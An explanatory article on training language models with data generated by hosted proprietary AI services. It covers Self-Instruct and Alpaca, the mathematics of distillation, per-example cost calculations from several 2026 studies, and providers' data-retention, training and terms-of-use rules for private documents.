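# Training models on data generated by proprietary AI services: costs, privacy limits and terms of use

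## How a hosted model's answers become training data

Developers of AI language models often train one model on text that another model generated. Most commonly, a developer sends requests to a commercial AI service, keeps the answers, and trains a model on the pairs of requests and answers. Engineers call this procedure distillation. They call the model that generates the examples the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training methods, the researcher Nathan Lambert judges that generated answers are now better for teaching models to follow requests than what most human writers can supply at scale.

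Cost, privacy and contract terms limit the use of a hosted model's answers as training data. Providers charge by the amount of text, so large datasets are expensive. The most useful examples may depend on private documents, such as medical records, that a developer has no right to share with an outside company. Most providers' terms also forbid customers to use the answers to develop competing models. Each limit can apply without the others. A hospital that can afford a large dataset, for example, may still have no right to send out its records.

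### Language models and where they run

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model's weights, which are numbers stored in the program, determine those probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to make the tokens of the training text more probable.

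In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer trains the model to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model has learned a great deal of language and fact, but it only continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions and may follow one with five more. Instruction tuning corrects this with a much smaller round of training on instruction data, which consists of requests paired with good answers. Any such further training of a pretrained model is called fine-tuning.

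A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a text, the prompt, and receives another, the output. Developers of proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights secret, so outsiders can use these models only in hosted form. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, under the licence its developer sets. Developers of open models also publish the training data and code, as far as the law allows. Many companies host open-weight models and rent out access to customers who lack the hardware to run them.

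### Self-Instruct

Until about 2022, people wrote most instruction data. This is slow work because annotators need imagination to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them. They also tend to fall back on tasks that researchers already study. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used the plain pretrained GPT-3, accessed through OpenAI's API, to both think of the tasks and solve them.

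"Self-Instruct" started with a pool of 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. In every round, a script drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and numbered them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The list ended with an empty "Task 9:". Since a pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, GPT-3 continued the list, and its tasks 9 to 15 became candidate instructions.

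Each instruction then needed an answer and often an input, such as a sentence to correct. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, its inputs tended to fit the same answer. For example, it mostly wrote correct sentences for the task of spotting grammatical errors. So for classification tasks, which have a small fixed set of possible answers, the script had GPT-3 list the answers first and then write an input to fit each one. GPT-3 had already identified the classification tasks in response to an earlier prompt with 31 labelled examples.

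In the final filtering step, the script compared each new instruction with those already in the pool using ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much two texts share the same words in the same order. It kept the instruction only if every score was below 0.7. It also dropped duplicates, examples whose output repeated the input, and instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

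Much of this data was wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 random examples and found a valid task in 92% of them but a correct and acceptable answer in only 58%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the set still raised its score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 tasks it had not seen. OpenAI's own instruction-tuned version of the time, developed with private user data and human annotators, reached 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty examples helped teach the model how to respond to requests, because most had the right format or were partly right.

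Here GPT-3 both generated the training data and was trained on it. In a variant, a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrote all the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on the rewritten set, whereas adding more of the original data had brought almost no gain beyond about 16,000 instructions.

### Alpaca

A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built a model, *Alpaca*, on that finding. They took the same 175 seed tasks but used text-davinci-003 as the teacher from the start. It generated 52,000 examples, which they used to train LLaMA 7B, a model with about seven billion weights that Meta had just released to researchers. According to the notes Stanford published with the code, the group also wrote a new prompt with explicit requirements and had the teacher produce twenty instructions at a time, which helped bring the API bill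 below $500.

Each example is a record with three fields. An invented one might look like this:

```
{
  "instruction": "Rewrite the message so that it sounds polite.",
  "input": "Send me the invoice today. You are already late.",
  "output": "Could you please send me the invoice today? I believe it is now overdue."
}
```

The training program joins the first two fields into a prompt and adjusts the student model's weights to make the tokens in the third field more probable after that prompt. For Alpaca, this took three hours on eight GPUs.

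Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher 89. The test is weak evidence of Alpaca's factual knowledge, because it was small, covered only single requests and was judged by the people who built the model. Alpaca's answers were short, like its teacher's, but it made up facts more often, naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that found the same pattern more widely. A student model can pick up its teacher's style and still be less accurate on facts.

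Strictly speaking, Alpaca showed that a proprietary model's data can be used to instruction-tune smaller open-weight models, though the textbook credits Self-Instruct. The conflict with providers' terms also arose with Alpaca. The Stanford group that built it allowed only academic use of the model, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models.

### What a hosted model can do in the pipeline

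Alpaca's teacher model generated both the requests and the answers. In current pipelines, a hosted model may do either task, or others that send different data to the provider and affect the student model differently.

| Job | What the provider receives | What reaches the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requests | A few example tasks | The requests |
| Writing answers | The requests | The answers, word for word |
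| Judging and filtering | Requests with candidate answers | Often just the choice of which answers stay |
| Turning documents into question-answer pairs | The documents themselves | Questions, and answers that quote or paraphrase the documents |
| Writing the pipeline's code | A description of the task | None of the code |

Prompts are short and cheap to generate, but good ones are scarce. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that recent instruction datasets contain around a million prompts and that getting them is often the hardest part, especially when each one needs a carefully built software environment for an AI agent to act in.

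Answers account for most of the text. Lambert's lecture gives approximate sizes for Alpaca's dataset (52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per example) and for OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set for training models to reason (1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per example). The growth comes from reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Most proprietary providers now hide or summarise these traces, which has pushed developers towards open-weight teachers. Training examples for agents are longer still, because each must include a whole trajectory, from the user's goal through every tool call and result to the final reply. Van Duijn and colleagues describe pipelines that check each trajectory for consistency before keeping it.

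A hosted model can also judge answers by scoring them, picking the better of two, or rejecting examples that fail some standard. The answers can come from anywhere, including the model being trained, so a dataset's quality may depend on a proprietary model even if the dataset contains none of that model's text. It is harder to tell whether a provider's terms cover this use than whether they cover copied answers.

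Private material most often enters training data when documents are turned into examples. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model reads an existing web document and writes a request that the document would answer well. The human text becomes the output field of the record, and the model selects the best pairs for training. Li and colleagues used their own LLaMA-based model. For LongForm, a dataset described in *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a proprietary model wrote the instructions for passages from existing collections such as Wikipedia. This raises little privacy concern for encyclopedia articles, but doing the same with a clinic's case notes or a bank's correspondence would send every document to the provider inside a prompt.

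Of these uses, writing code relies least on the hosted model. A developer can ask the model for a script that splits documents, removes duplicates or checks formats, then run it locally without sending the data to the provider. The developer pays for the script once, however many records it processes.

### Kinds of distillation

Before language models took over the field, distillation had a narrower technical meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between the two carries information about how the network sees the world. To make such small numbers count in training, Hinton and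 colleagues softened them. A network first computes a raw score z for each answer and then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the scores are 6 for car, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%, and the student can learn from the whole ranking. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities.

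In its original form, distilling a language model means matching the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every token. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot do this. The customer sees only the token the teacher chose, not the probabilities of the alternatives, so the training target becomes 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. Van Duijn and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which is what the Alpaca group did. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the original technique as impossible through an API because providers do not expose the necessary information. Most people now use "distillation" for the text-based method, and sometimes also for using a stronger model as a judge.

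Laboratories also distil their own models, to which no outside provider's terms apply. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a complaint about competitors, describes this as routine among leading developers, who use it to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. A laboratory holds its own teacher's weights, so it can use the full probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Qwen3's small models generate text and learn to match the large model's scores for it, using about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Lambert's lecture explains that teacher and student must split text into the same tokens, which is one reason the technique is common within a single company's model family.

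Distilling a model through its API is different from copying its weights. Anyone who obtains the weight file has the complete model and can run it without any training. Sokhansanj (2026), in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to the phrase "model theft" for this reason. Someone who distils through an API does not break into internal systems or download weights or source code, and cannot see the teacher's inner workings. The student keeps its own architecture and weights, and comes to resemble the teacher mainly on the kinds of request that the dataset covers.

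## What generating the data costs

Early projects spent little on generated data. Stanford, for example, paid OpenAI less than $500 for Alpaca's 52,000 examples, about one cent each. In 2026 developers and researchers reported costs from a fraction of a cent to more than $100 per item. The teacher model's price explains only part of that range. The length of each example, the amount of checking and the number of rejected attempts can matter just as much.

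### The cost formula

Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output than for input, often five times as much. For a developer, the cost of one usable example is:

```
cost per kept example =
    (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + judging)
    ÷ share of examples kept
```

The judging cost is whatever the developer pays to check an example, such as a second model's tokens or the computing time for running tests. Dividing by the share of examples kept accounts for rejected examples, which cost as much to generate as accepted ones. Requests that a provider's safety filters wrongly block also lower that share.

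The share of generated data worth keeping can be very small. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, used an open-weight model to plant security flaws in real C and C++ programs as practice material for agents that repair software. They kept a flaw only if the program still passed all its own tests and a script could trigger the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 passed, or 6.4%. The electricity for all the attempts cost $253, which is about 1.6 cents per attempt but 24 cents per kept flaw, because nearly 15 attempts failed for each one that passed.

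Some billing rules change the prices in the formula. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for one of its flagship models, requests sent through the batch service cost half the standard rate. Batches work well for datasets of single questions and answers, where the requests are independent and nobody is waiting for the replies, but poorly for agents, whose next request depends on the result of the last one. OpenAI gives the same discount for Flex, a slower service that answers requests one at a time.

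When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses the stored result and charges much less for that text, which is called cached input. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text and 0.1 times the normal price for each later use. Sending the same long instructions twice therefore costs 1.35 times the normal price of sending them once, instead of 2 times, and each further use adds 0.1.

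Reasoning makes data more expensive to generate because providers charge for reasoning traces as output, even when the customer never sees them. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions from scanned financial records, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 16,100 output tokens per attempt, of which 5,100 were reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 8,000, of which 4,700 were reasoning. Terra's list price is $12 per million output tokens, so a customer who receives only the visible part pays about $29 per million tokens of usable text.

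### What a fixed budget buys

The best-documented costs for chat data come from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a developer with a fixed budget should hire people or generate the data. Each example was a preference pair, meaning a request and two answers, with one answer marked as better. An open-weight model with eight billion weights wrote the conversations and both answers. A larger open-weight model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the two answers 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote decided which was marked as better.

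Banerjee and colleagues priced the tokens at the rates of Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models. The writer cost $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens, and the judge cost $0.29 and $0.59. For the dataset on helpfulness, with token counts in millions, the sums are:

```
generation:  273.42 × $0.05 +    23.66 × $0.08  =  $15.56
judging:     957.73 × $0.29 + 1,313.43 × $0.59  =  $1,052.67
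```

Judging cost 68 times as much as writing. The judge's tokens were more expensive, and there were far more of them, because the judge voted 32 times on each of 105,882 pairs. That made almost 3.4 million judgments, each with about 390 tokens of output. Banerjee and colleagues then dropped tied pairs, leaving 105,128 at about one cent each.

The same tokens would cost far more from a leading proprietary model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, generation would cost $3,134 and judging $60,199, a total of $63,333, or 60 cents a pair. This estimate is rough because another model would split the text into different tokens and write answers of a different length. With one vote per pair instead of 32, the total would fall to about $5,000.

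To compare the data sources, Banerjee and colleagues trained three open-weight models of seven or eight billion weights, first on the better answers alone and then on the pairs. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each source, and also $13,000 on human data. They estimated that human data cost $1.30 per example, based on payments to crowdworkers in an earlier project. At that price, $1,000 buys 769 human examples, compared with roughly 98,000 generated ones. They measured each trained model's win rate, which is how often another language model preferred its answer to a reference answer on 2,048 unseen requests.

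Most of the improvement in helpfulness from generated data came within the first few hundred dollars, while models trained on the same value of human data barely changed. The gains then stopped, and the win rate of one of the three models, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the budget rose to $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that data from a single small writer model and a single judge adds little new after that point.

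Human data caught up with generated data on helpfulness only when $13,000 was spent on it, and it beat the best generated result for only two of the three models. It never caught up on summarisation, where small amounts even did harm. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate dropped from 0.41 to 0.20 after training on 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover. Splitting $13,000 between human and generated data generally gave worse results than using the better source alone.

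Two things weaken the comparison. First, one language model marked the generated data and another scored the results, so the two may share biases that people don't have. Banerjee and colleagues checked the scoring model's judgments against those of two of their own team on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time, which is reassuring. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so that result rests on a noisier measure. Second, "human data" covers sources of very different quality. Training on a set inferred from votes on Reddit comments made all three models worse.

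The result also depends on cheap models. At one cent a pair, generated data cost about 1/127 as much as human data. At Fable 5.2's list price, the same recipe would still cost about half as much as human data, and $400 would buy some 660 pairs instead of 39,000. A stronger model might need fewer pairs to reach the same quality, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test proprietary models and warn against assuming that their curves apply to them.

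### Why agent data costs more than chat data

An agent sends the model a new request after every tool call, such as opening a file. Each request has to contain the entire history so far, so the provider repeatedly processes the early steps.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on coding agents in *SERA*. They examined 100 trajectories from SWE-smith, an older dataset in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired programs that the dataset's makers had deliberately broken, and scaled the counts to a trajectory of 32,000 tokens. The average trajectory took 35 calls, during which the provider read about 749,000 tokens of old history from its cache and 24,000 tokens of new tool results, and the model wrote 7,700 tokens. Producing a 32,000-token training example therefore meant processing about 781,000 tokens.

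If each call adds a similar amount of text, the total history the model rereads grows with the square of the number of calls, so a trajectory twice as long costs about four times as much in cached reading. Without caching, rereading the history alone would cost $2.25 per trajectory at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens. At the cached price of $0.30 per million, it costs 22 cents, which is still more than half the cost of the model's work on the task.

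Anthropic also charged $3.75 per million tokens to store text in the cache for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shen and colleagues left this charge out, but it would add a few cents at most. On longer tasks, storage becomes a main expense. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.56 on average, nearly half of it for storing text.

SERA itself is a cheaper way of making such trajectories. The teacher model receives a random function from a code library and a vague hint about a type of problem, and changes the code in response. It then writes a description of its change, in the form that programmers use to propose one to a project. In a second attempt it sees only that description and tries to reproduce the change. A script compares the two versions line by line:

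r = (lines of the first change that also appear in the second) / (lines in the first change)

Earlier methods kept a trajectory only if the repaired program passed its tests. Shen and colleagues found this unnecessary. In training sets of up to 7,400 examples, models trained on trajectories with r = 0, where the second attempt shared no lines with the first, did as well as those trained on perfect matches. The share kept in the cost formula is therefore close to 1, and a developer does not need to build test environments. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong attempt teaches useful skills, such as finding the right place in the code and turning an intention into an edit.

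They compared four ways of producing a trajectory. GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6 are open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, which also hosts them.

| Dataset | Teacher | Where it ran | Generation per trajectory | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's API | $0.467 | $0.523 |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai's API | $0.114 | $0.170 |
| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai's API | $0.036 | $0.092 |
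| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | GPUs at $2 an hour | $0.131 | $0.187 |

The self-hosted figure is for GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller of the two models, so it should be compared with the $0.036 for the same model through Z.ai's API, which was 3.7 times cheaper. The self-hosted figure is close to the API figure for GLM-4.6, but that compares two different models. The API figures are estimates, since Shen and colleagues applied list prices to the token counts from SWE-smith's trajectories.

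The trained models scored well for their cost on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software, where an agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. The starting model, Qwen 3-32B, solved 24.4%. Training on 16,000 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air raised this to 46.6%, while the teacher itself solved 50.5%. Generating the data and training on it cost $1,469 with the hosted teacher or $2,987 on rented GPUs. The best version was trained on data from GLM-4.6 and solved 49.5%, or 54.2% when it could read 64,000 tokens at a time instead of 32,000. Returns fell quickly with scale, since the first 400 trajectories, which cost $75 on rented GPUs, had already raised the score to 33.5%.

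Shen and colleagues also report that SERA reaches SWE-smith's result 57 times more cheaply. Most of that saving comes from needing far fewer trajectories for the same score, not from token prices. A SERA trajectory on rented GPUs is only 2.8 times cheaper than a SWE-smith one. The $60 in the 57-fold comparison would pay for about 320 trajectories, slightly fewer than the smallest set they tested.

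The table below applies late-2026 list prices, in dollars per million tokens, to the 105,128 preference pairs and the single coding trajectory described above. The prices for the first four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the GLM price is the one Shen and colleagues used in January. The trajectory costs follow Shen and colleagues' method and leave out the surcharge for storing text.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Preference dataset | One trajectory |
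|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 1.00 | 50 | $79,166 | $1.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 0.20 | 40 | $63,333 | $0.65 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 0.20 | 10 | $15,833 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | $792 | $0.014 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.10 | $1,717 | $0.036 |

All of these models except the last are proprietary, but GPT-6 Luna would have produced the preference data for less than the $1,068 that the open-weight models cost at Groq's prices. The prices of OpenAI's models differ by a factor of 100. For agents, the price of cached input matters most. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have fairly similar output prices, but a trajectory costs half as much with Fable because Anthropic charges a fifth as much as OpenAI for cached history.

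These prices will soon be out of date. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the previous version. Groq changed its price page soon after Banerjee and colleagues took their figures from it, and the page no longer lists the models they used.

### Hosted models against one's own GPUs

A developer who owns or rents GPUs can run an open-weight teacher without paying per-token fees. Whether this saves money depends on which GPU costs are counted.

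Lbath and colleagues put the total for CyberForge at $1,032, compared with an estimated $1,237 if they had bought every token from a hosting company. After planting the flaws, they had two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, repair them and recorded the successful trajectories. The gap looks small because both totals include $748 for GPT-5.4-mini, which ran only as a hosted model. The rest cost $284 on their own machines and would have cost an estimated $489 at hosted prices.

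Lbath and colleagues' own machines look cheap because they counted only the electricity. Planting the flaws took 775 hours on a server with two H100 GPUs, which used $192 of electricity. Renting the same hardware at the $2 per GPU-hour that Shen and colleagues assumed would have cost about $3,100, and buying the same tokens at the price of a hosted Gemma model would have cost about $371. The $3,100 is too high because the server was also doing other work for part of that time, but correcting it is unlikely to change the ranking of the three options. Running the model itself is therefore cheapest for a group that already has idle GPUs and most expensive for one that has to rent them. Hosting companies can probably charge so little because they keep each GPU busy with many customers' requests at once.

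Lbath and colleagues paid half of OpenAI's standard rate for GPT-5.4-mini, the same as the batch and Flex prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*. Their results give some idea of what they gained for the extra money. The largest student, Gemma 4 31B, solved 58.0% of a set of security repairs before training, 64.7% after training on its own successful trajectories and 72.7% after training on GPT-5.4-mini's. GPT-5.4-mini's advantage as a teacher was only 0.7 points for the middle-sized student, and the smallest did slightly better with Gemma as its teacher. On a second test, in other programming languages, students of every size did better with GPT-5.4-mini as their teacher.

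Labelling hospital reports is a different case, because each request is short and the number of requests may be large. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 2,000 reports of head scans by the age of any bleeding they described. They then trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model, to do the same labelling. Each request held about 808 input tokens and 42 output tokens. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each label cost $0.0024. Labelling the whole set cost $4.88, and the training run cost $1.17.

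Training raised the model's score from 0.667 to 0.845, close to its teacher's 0.850, on a scale from 0 to 1 (macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the categories). The test had only 100 reports, with five or six showing each of the two rarest kinds of bleeding, so the scores for those kinds are uncertain. Mansuri and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 2,000 invented reports for training. This cost $32.62, nearly seven times as much as labelling real ones, and the resulting model scored 0.645, no better than before training.

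Running the trained model locally costs about $0.00016 per report by their estimate. They then asked how many reports a year would repay the $6 of preparation, spread over three years:

annual break-even volume = (one-time cost / 3) / (API cost per report − local cost per report)

With a one-time cost of $6.05 and per-report costs of $0.00244 and $0.00016, the result is about 900 reports a year. At the discounted batch price, it rises to 1,900. If the one-time cost covers all 20 training runs in the study, not just the one that produced the final model, the result is about 10,500.

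The low figure depends on how the study prices the GPU. Mansuri and colleagues assumed an $8,000 card would be used 4,000 hours a year for three years, and charged the project only for the hours it needed. A hospital that bought the card only for this task would have to process about 1.1 million reports a year to break even with the standard API. The estimate also leaves out the salaries of the engineers and of the radiologists who checked the test reports. Near the study's break-even point, the savings are tiny, since labeling 900 reports a year through the API costs $2.20. Avoiding that bill would not justify building a system, though privacy or stability might.

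### When hosted models are expensive

Hosted models are inexpensive for small datasets of short examples, and staff time costs more than the tokens. Labelling 2,000 radiology reports cost less than $5. Alpaca's dataset holds about 10 million tokens. Generating it today would cost about $500 with GPT-6 Astra, even if every token were billed as output, and about $5 with GPT-6 Luna.

If a cheap teacher is good enough, a hosted open-weight model often costs less than renting the GPUs to run it, even for many large datasets. A more expensive teacher is not always better. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen 3-32B on nearly equal numbers of SERA trajectories from different teachers, it scored 30.0% with trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 38.5% with those from the far cheaper GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.6 was a better teacher than GLM-4.5-Air only on larger datasets. *A Controlled Study of Models,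 Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) also found little link between spending and success. Claude Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.1 and scored higher, with 77% against 64%.

The claim is true when a developer needs both a frontier model and long outputs. OpenThoughts 3, the set of reasoning examples mentioned earlier, has about 10 billion tokens. Generating that many at GPT-6 Astra's output price would cost about $500,000, or half that through the batch service, and the customer would still not receive the model's full reasoning. At GPT-6 Luna's price, it would cost $5,000.

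Running even a few agents on difficult tasks is expensive, partly because a developer may have to discard many of their attempts. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the simulated health records, genes and proteins of 54,000 invented people and at most 30 turns to work out which proteins cause a disease. The environment can generate new cases as needed and score every answer, so a developer could use it for training as well as testing. The best of the nine agents, Claude Opus 5, averaged only 40 points out of 100, so a developer who kept only good attempts would pay for many poor ones.

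Other tests of agents show how quickly the price rises with the length of the task.

| Test | Task | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| *NFTBench* (2026) | Carrying out transactions in digital collectibles | $0.009 (GPT-6 Luna) to $0.389 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| *Video2World* (2026) | Building interactive simulations from video | Under $2 (small, fast models) to about $14 (Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) |
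| *AutoSciBench* (2026) | Writing and solving new scientific test questions | $22 (Claude Opus 4.8) to $114 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The last of these is the closest to generating training data, because the agents wrote the questions themselves. Programming and solving the tasks accounted for 79% to 92% of the cost. A thousand such questions would cost between $22,000 and $114,000. Here too the more expensive model did not do better, as Opus 4.8 cost less than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three scientific fields and wrote harder questions.

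Few developers generate a dataset only once, and each repetition adds to the cost. They test several prompts and filters before choosing which to use, and they start again when the provider withdraws the model or the subject changes. In the radiology study, the 20 training runs together cost 57 times as much as the one that Mansuri and colleagues would deploy.

Software companies face this problem continually because their code changes every week. Shen and colleagues found that about 8,000 trajectories from a single code library were enough for a student to match its teacher on that library, in two of the three libraries they tried. At the prices in the table above, 8,000 trajectories cost about $5,200 with Claude Fable 5.2 and about $290 with hosted GLM-4.5-Air. A company that refreshed its data every month for ten libraries would pay roughly $625,000 a year with Claude Fable 5.2 and $34,000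 with GLM-4.5-Air.

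## Why private documents often cannot be sent to a hosted model

Mansuri and colleagues labelled 2,000 radiology reports through OpenAI's API for less than $5, so most hospitals could afford to turn their own records into training data this way. But they would have to send every record to another company.

People who say private data cannot be used with hosted models may have any of four problems in mind. The provider might train its own models on the documents. It might store them, and they could later be stolen or a court could order the provider to hand them over. Privacy law might restrict the transfer. Or the documents might belong to someone who has forbidden the holder to share them. A business contract with the provider largely prevents training on the documents, but it does not lift an owner's ban on sharing them.

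### What happens to one hospital note

Suppose a hospital wants to generate questions and answers from its discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when patients go home. A script puts one summary into a prompt and sends it to OpenAI's API.

OpenAI encrypts the note in transit and in storage, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. But a model can only work on decrypted text, so a server has to decrypt the note first, and that server may belong to a subcontractor. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare, which decrypts them within the chosen region.

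While the model reads the note, the server may cache intermediate results. These are numbers computed from the note, not readable text, and OpenAI may keep them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours.

By default, OpenAI also keeps logs to check for abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. The Responses API, one of its main text services, separately stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. If the hospital uploads its notes as a file, OpenAI keeps the file until the hospital deletes it.

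The provider's employees may read some of this material. Google lets authorised staff examine prompts that its classifiers have flagged, and it keeps those prompts for up to 90 days. For its newest models, Anthropic limits such reviews to a small group and records every access, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). A discharge summary about a poisoning or an assault could plausibly be flagged.

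The generated questions and answers go back to the hospital and may contain passages from the note. The provider's deletion schedule does not cover this copy, so the hospital has to protect the new dataset as carefully as the records themselves.

### Training and storage by type of account

The type of account largely determines what a provider may do with a private document. Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only when the customer has opted in. It trains on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, unless the user turns this off.

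Anthropic (2025) gave existing individual users until October 8, 2025 to allow or refuse training on their chats if they wanted to keep using Claude. If they allow it, Anthropic may keep their chats in de-identified form for up to five years (*How long do you store my data?*). Users who change their minds can stop future training, but Anthropic does not remove their data from models it has already trained.

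Google's use of developers' data depends on whether they pay. According to its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google uses prompts and answers from the unpaid quota to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary of a later version, describes the same division between free and paid use. A student who used the free quota to turn interview transcripts into training examples would give Google the right to use the interviews. Google states in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* that on Google Cloud, its service for businesses, it does not train on customers' data without permission.

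| Access | Does the provider train on the content? | How long does it keep the content? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; files and batches until the customer deletes them |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training |
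| Claude API | Only with permission | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days for the newest models |
| Gemini app, individual accounts | Yes, unless the user turns it off | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity saving off; up to 3 years for chats chosen for human review |
| Google Cloud | Only with permission | Up to 24 hours in caches; up to 90 days for flagged prompts |

Google (2025) gave the Gemini app's retention periods of 72 hours and three years in its privacy notice of March 2025, and Terms.Law (2026), a legal information site, found the same periods in June 2026. ConductAtlas quotes the 18-month default from Google's notice.

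Anthropic describes its API data retention slightly differently on two pages. In *How long do you store my organization's data?* it promises to delete prompts and outputs within 30 days, while in *API and data retention* it states that it does not keep them by default, except for its newest models. Both pages allow Anthropic to keep a conversation for up to two years if an automated system flags it as a violation of the usage policy.

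Customers cannot inspect a provider's training set, so they have to trust its promise not to train on their documents. All three companies have at least published this commitment for business customers, and much of their revenue depends on it. Storage is the harder problem because providers have their own reasons to keep data.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Customers have to ask for it. OpenAI must approve each applicant, and Anthropic's sales team sets it up separately for each organisation.

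Zero-retention arrangements do not cover features that depend on storage, including some of the most useful for making datasets. The half-price batch services have to store each job until it is finished. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, and OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also excludes file uploads and its fine-tuning service. Developers can miss the exclusion because Anthropic's API accepts batches from customers on its older zero-retention arrangement and stores them for the usual 29 days.

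Losing the batch discount would add only $2.44 to the bill for the 2,000 radiology reports, but about $250,000 to the bill for a dataset the size of OpenThoughts 3 at GPT-6 Astra's price. Using OpenAI's Flex service should avoid that extra cost.

Some content is exempt from zero retention whatever features the customer uses. Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged conversations still applies. OpenAI keeps images for staff review if its classifier identifies them as possible child sexual abuse material.

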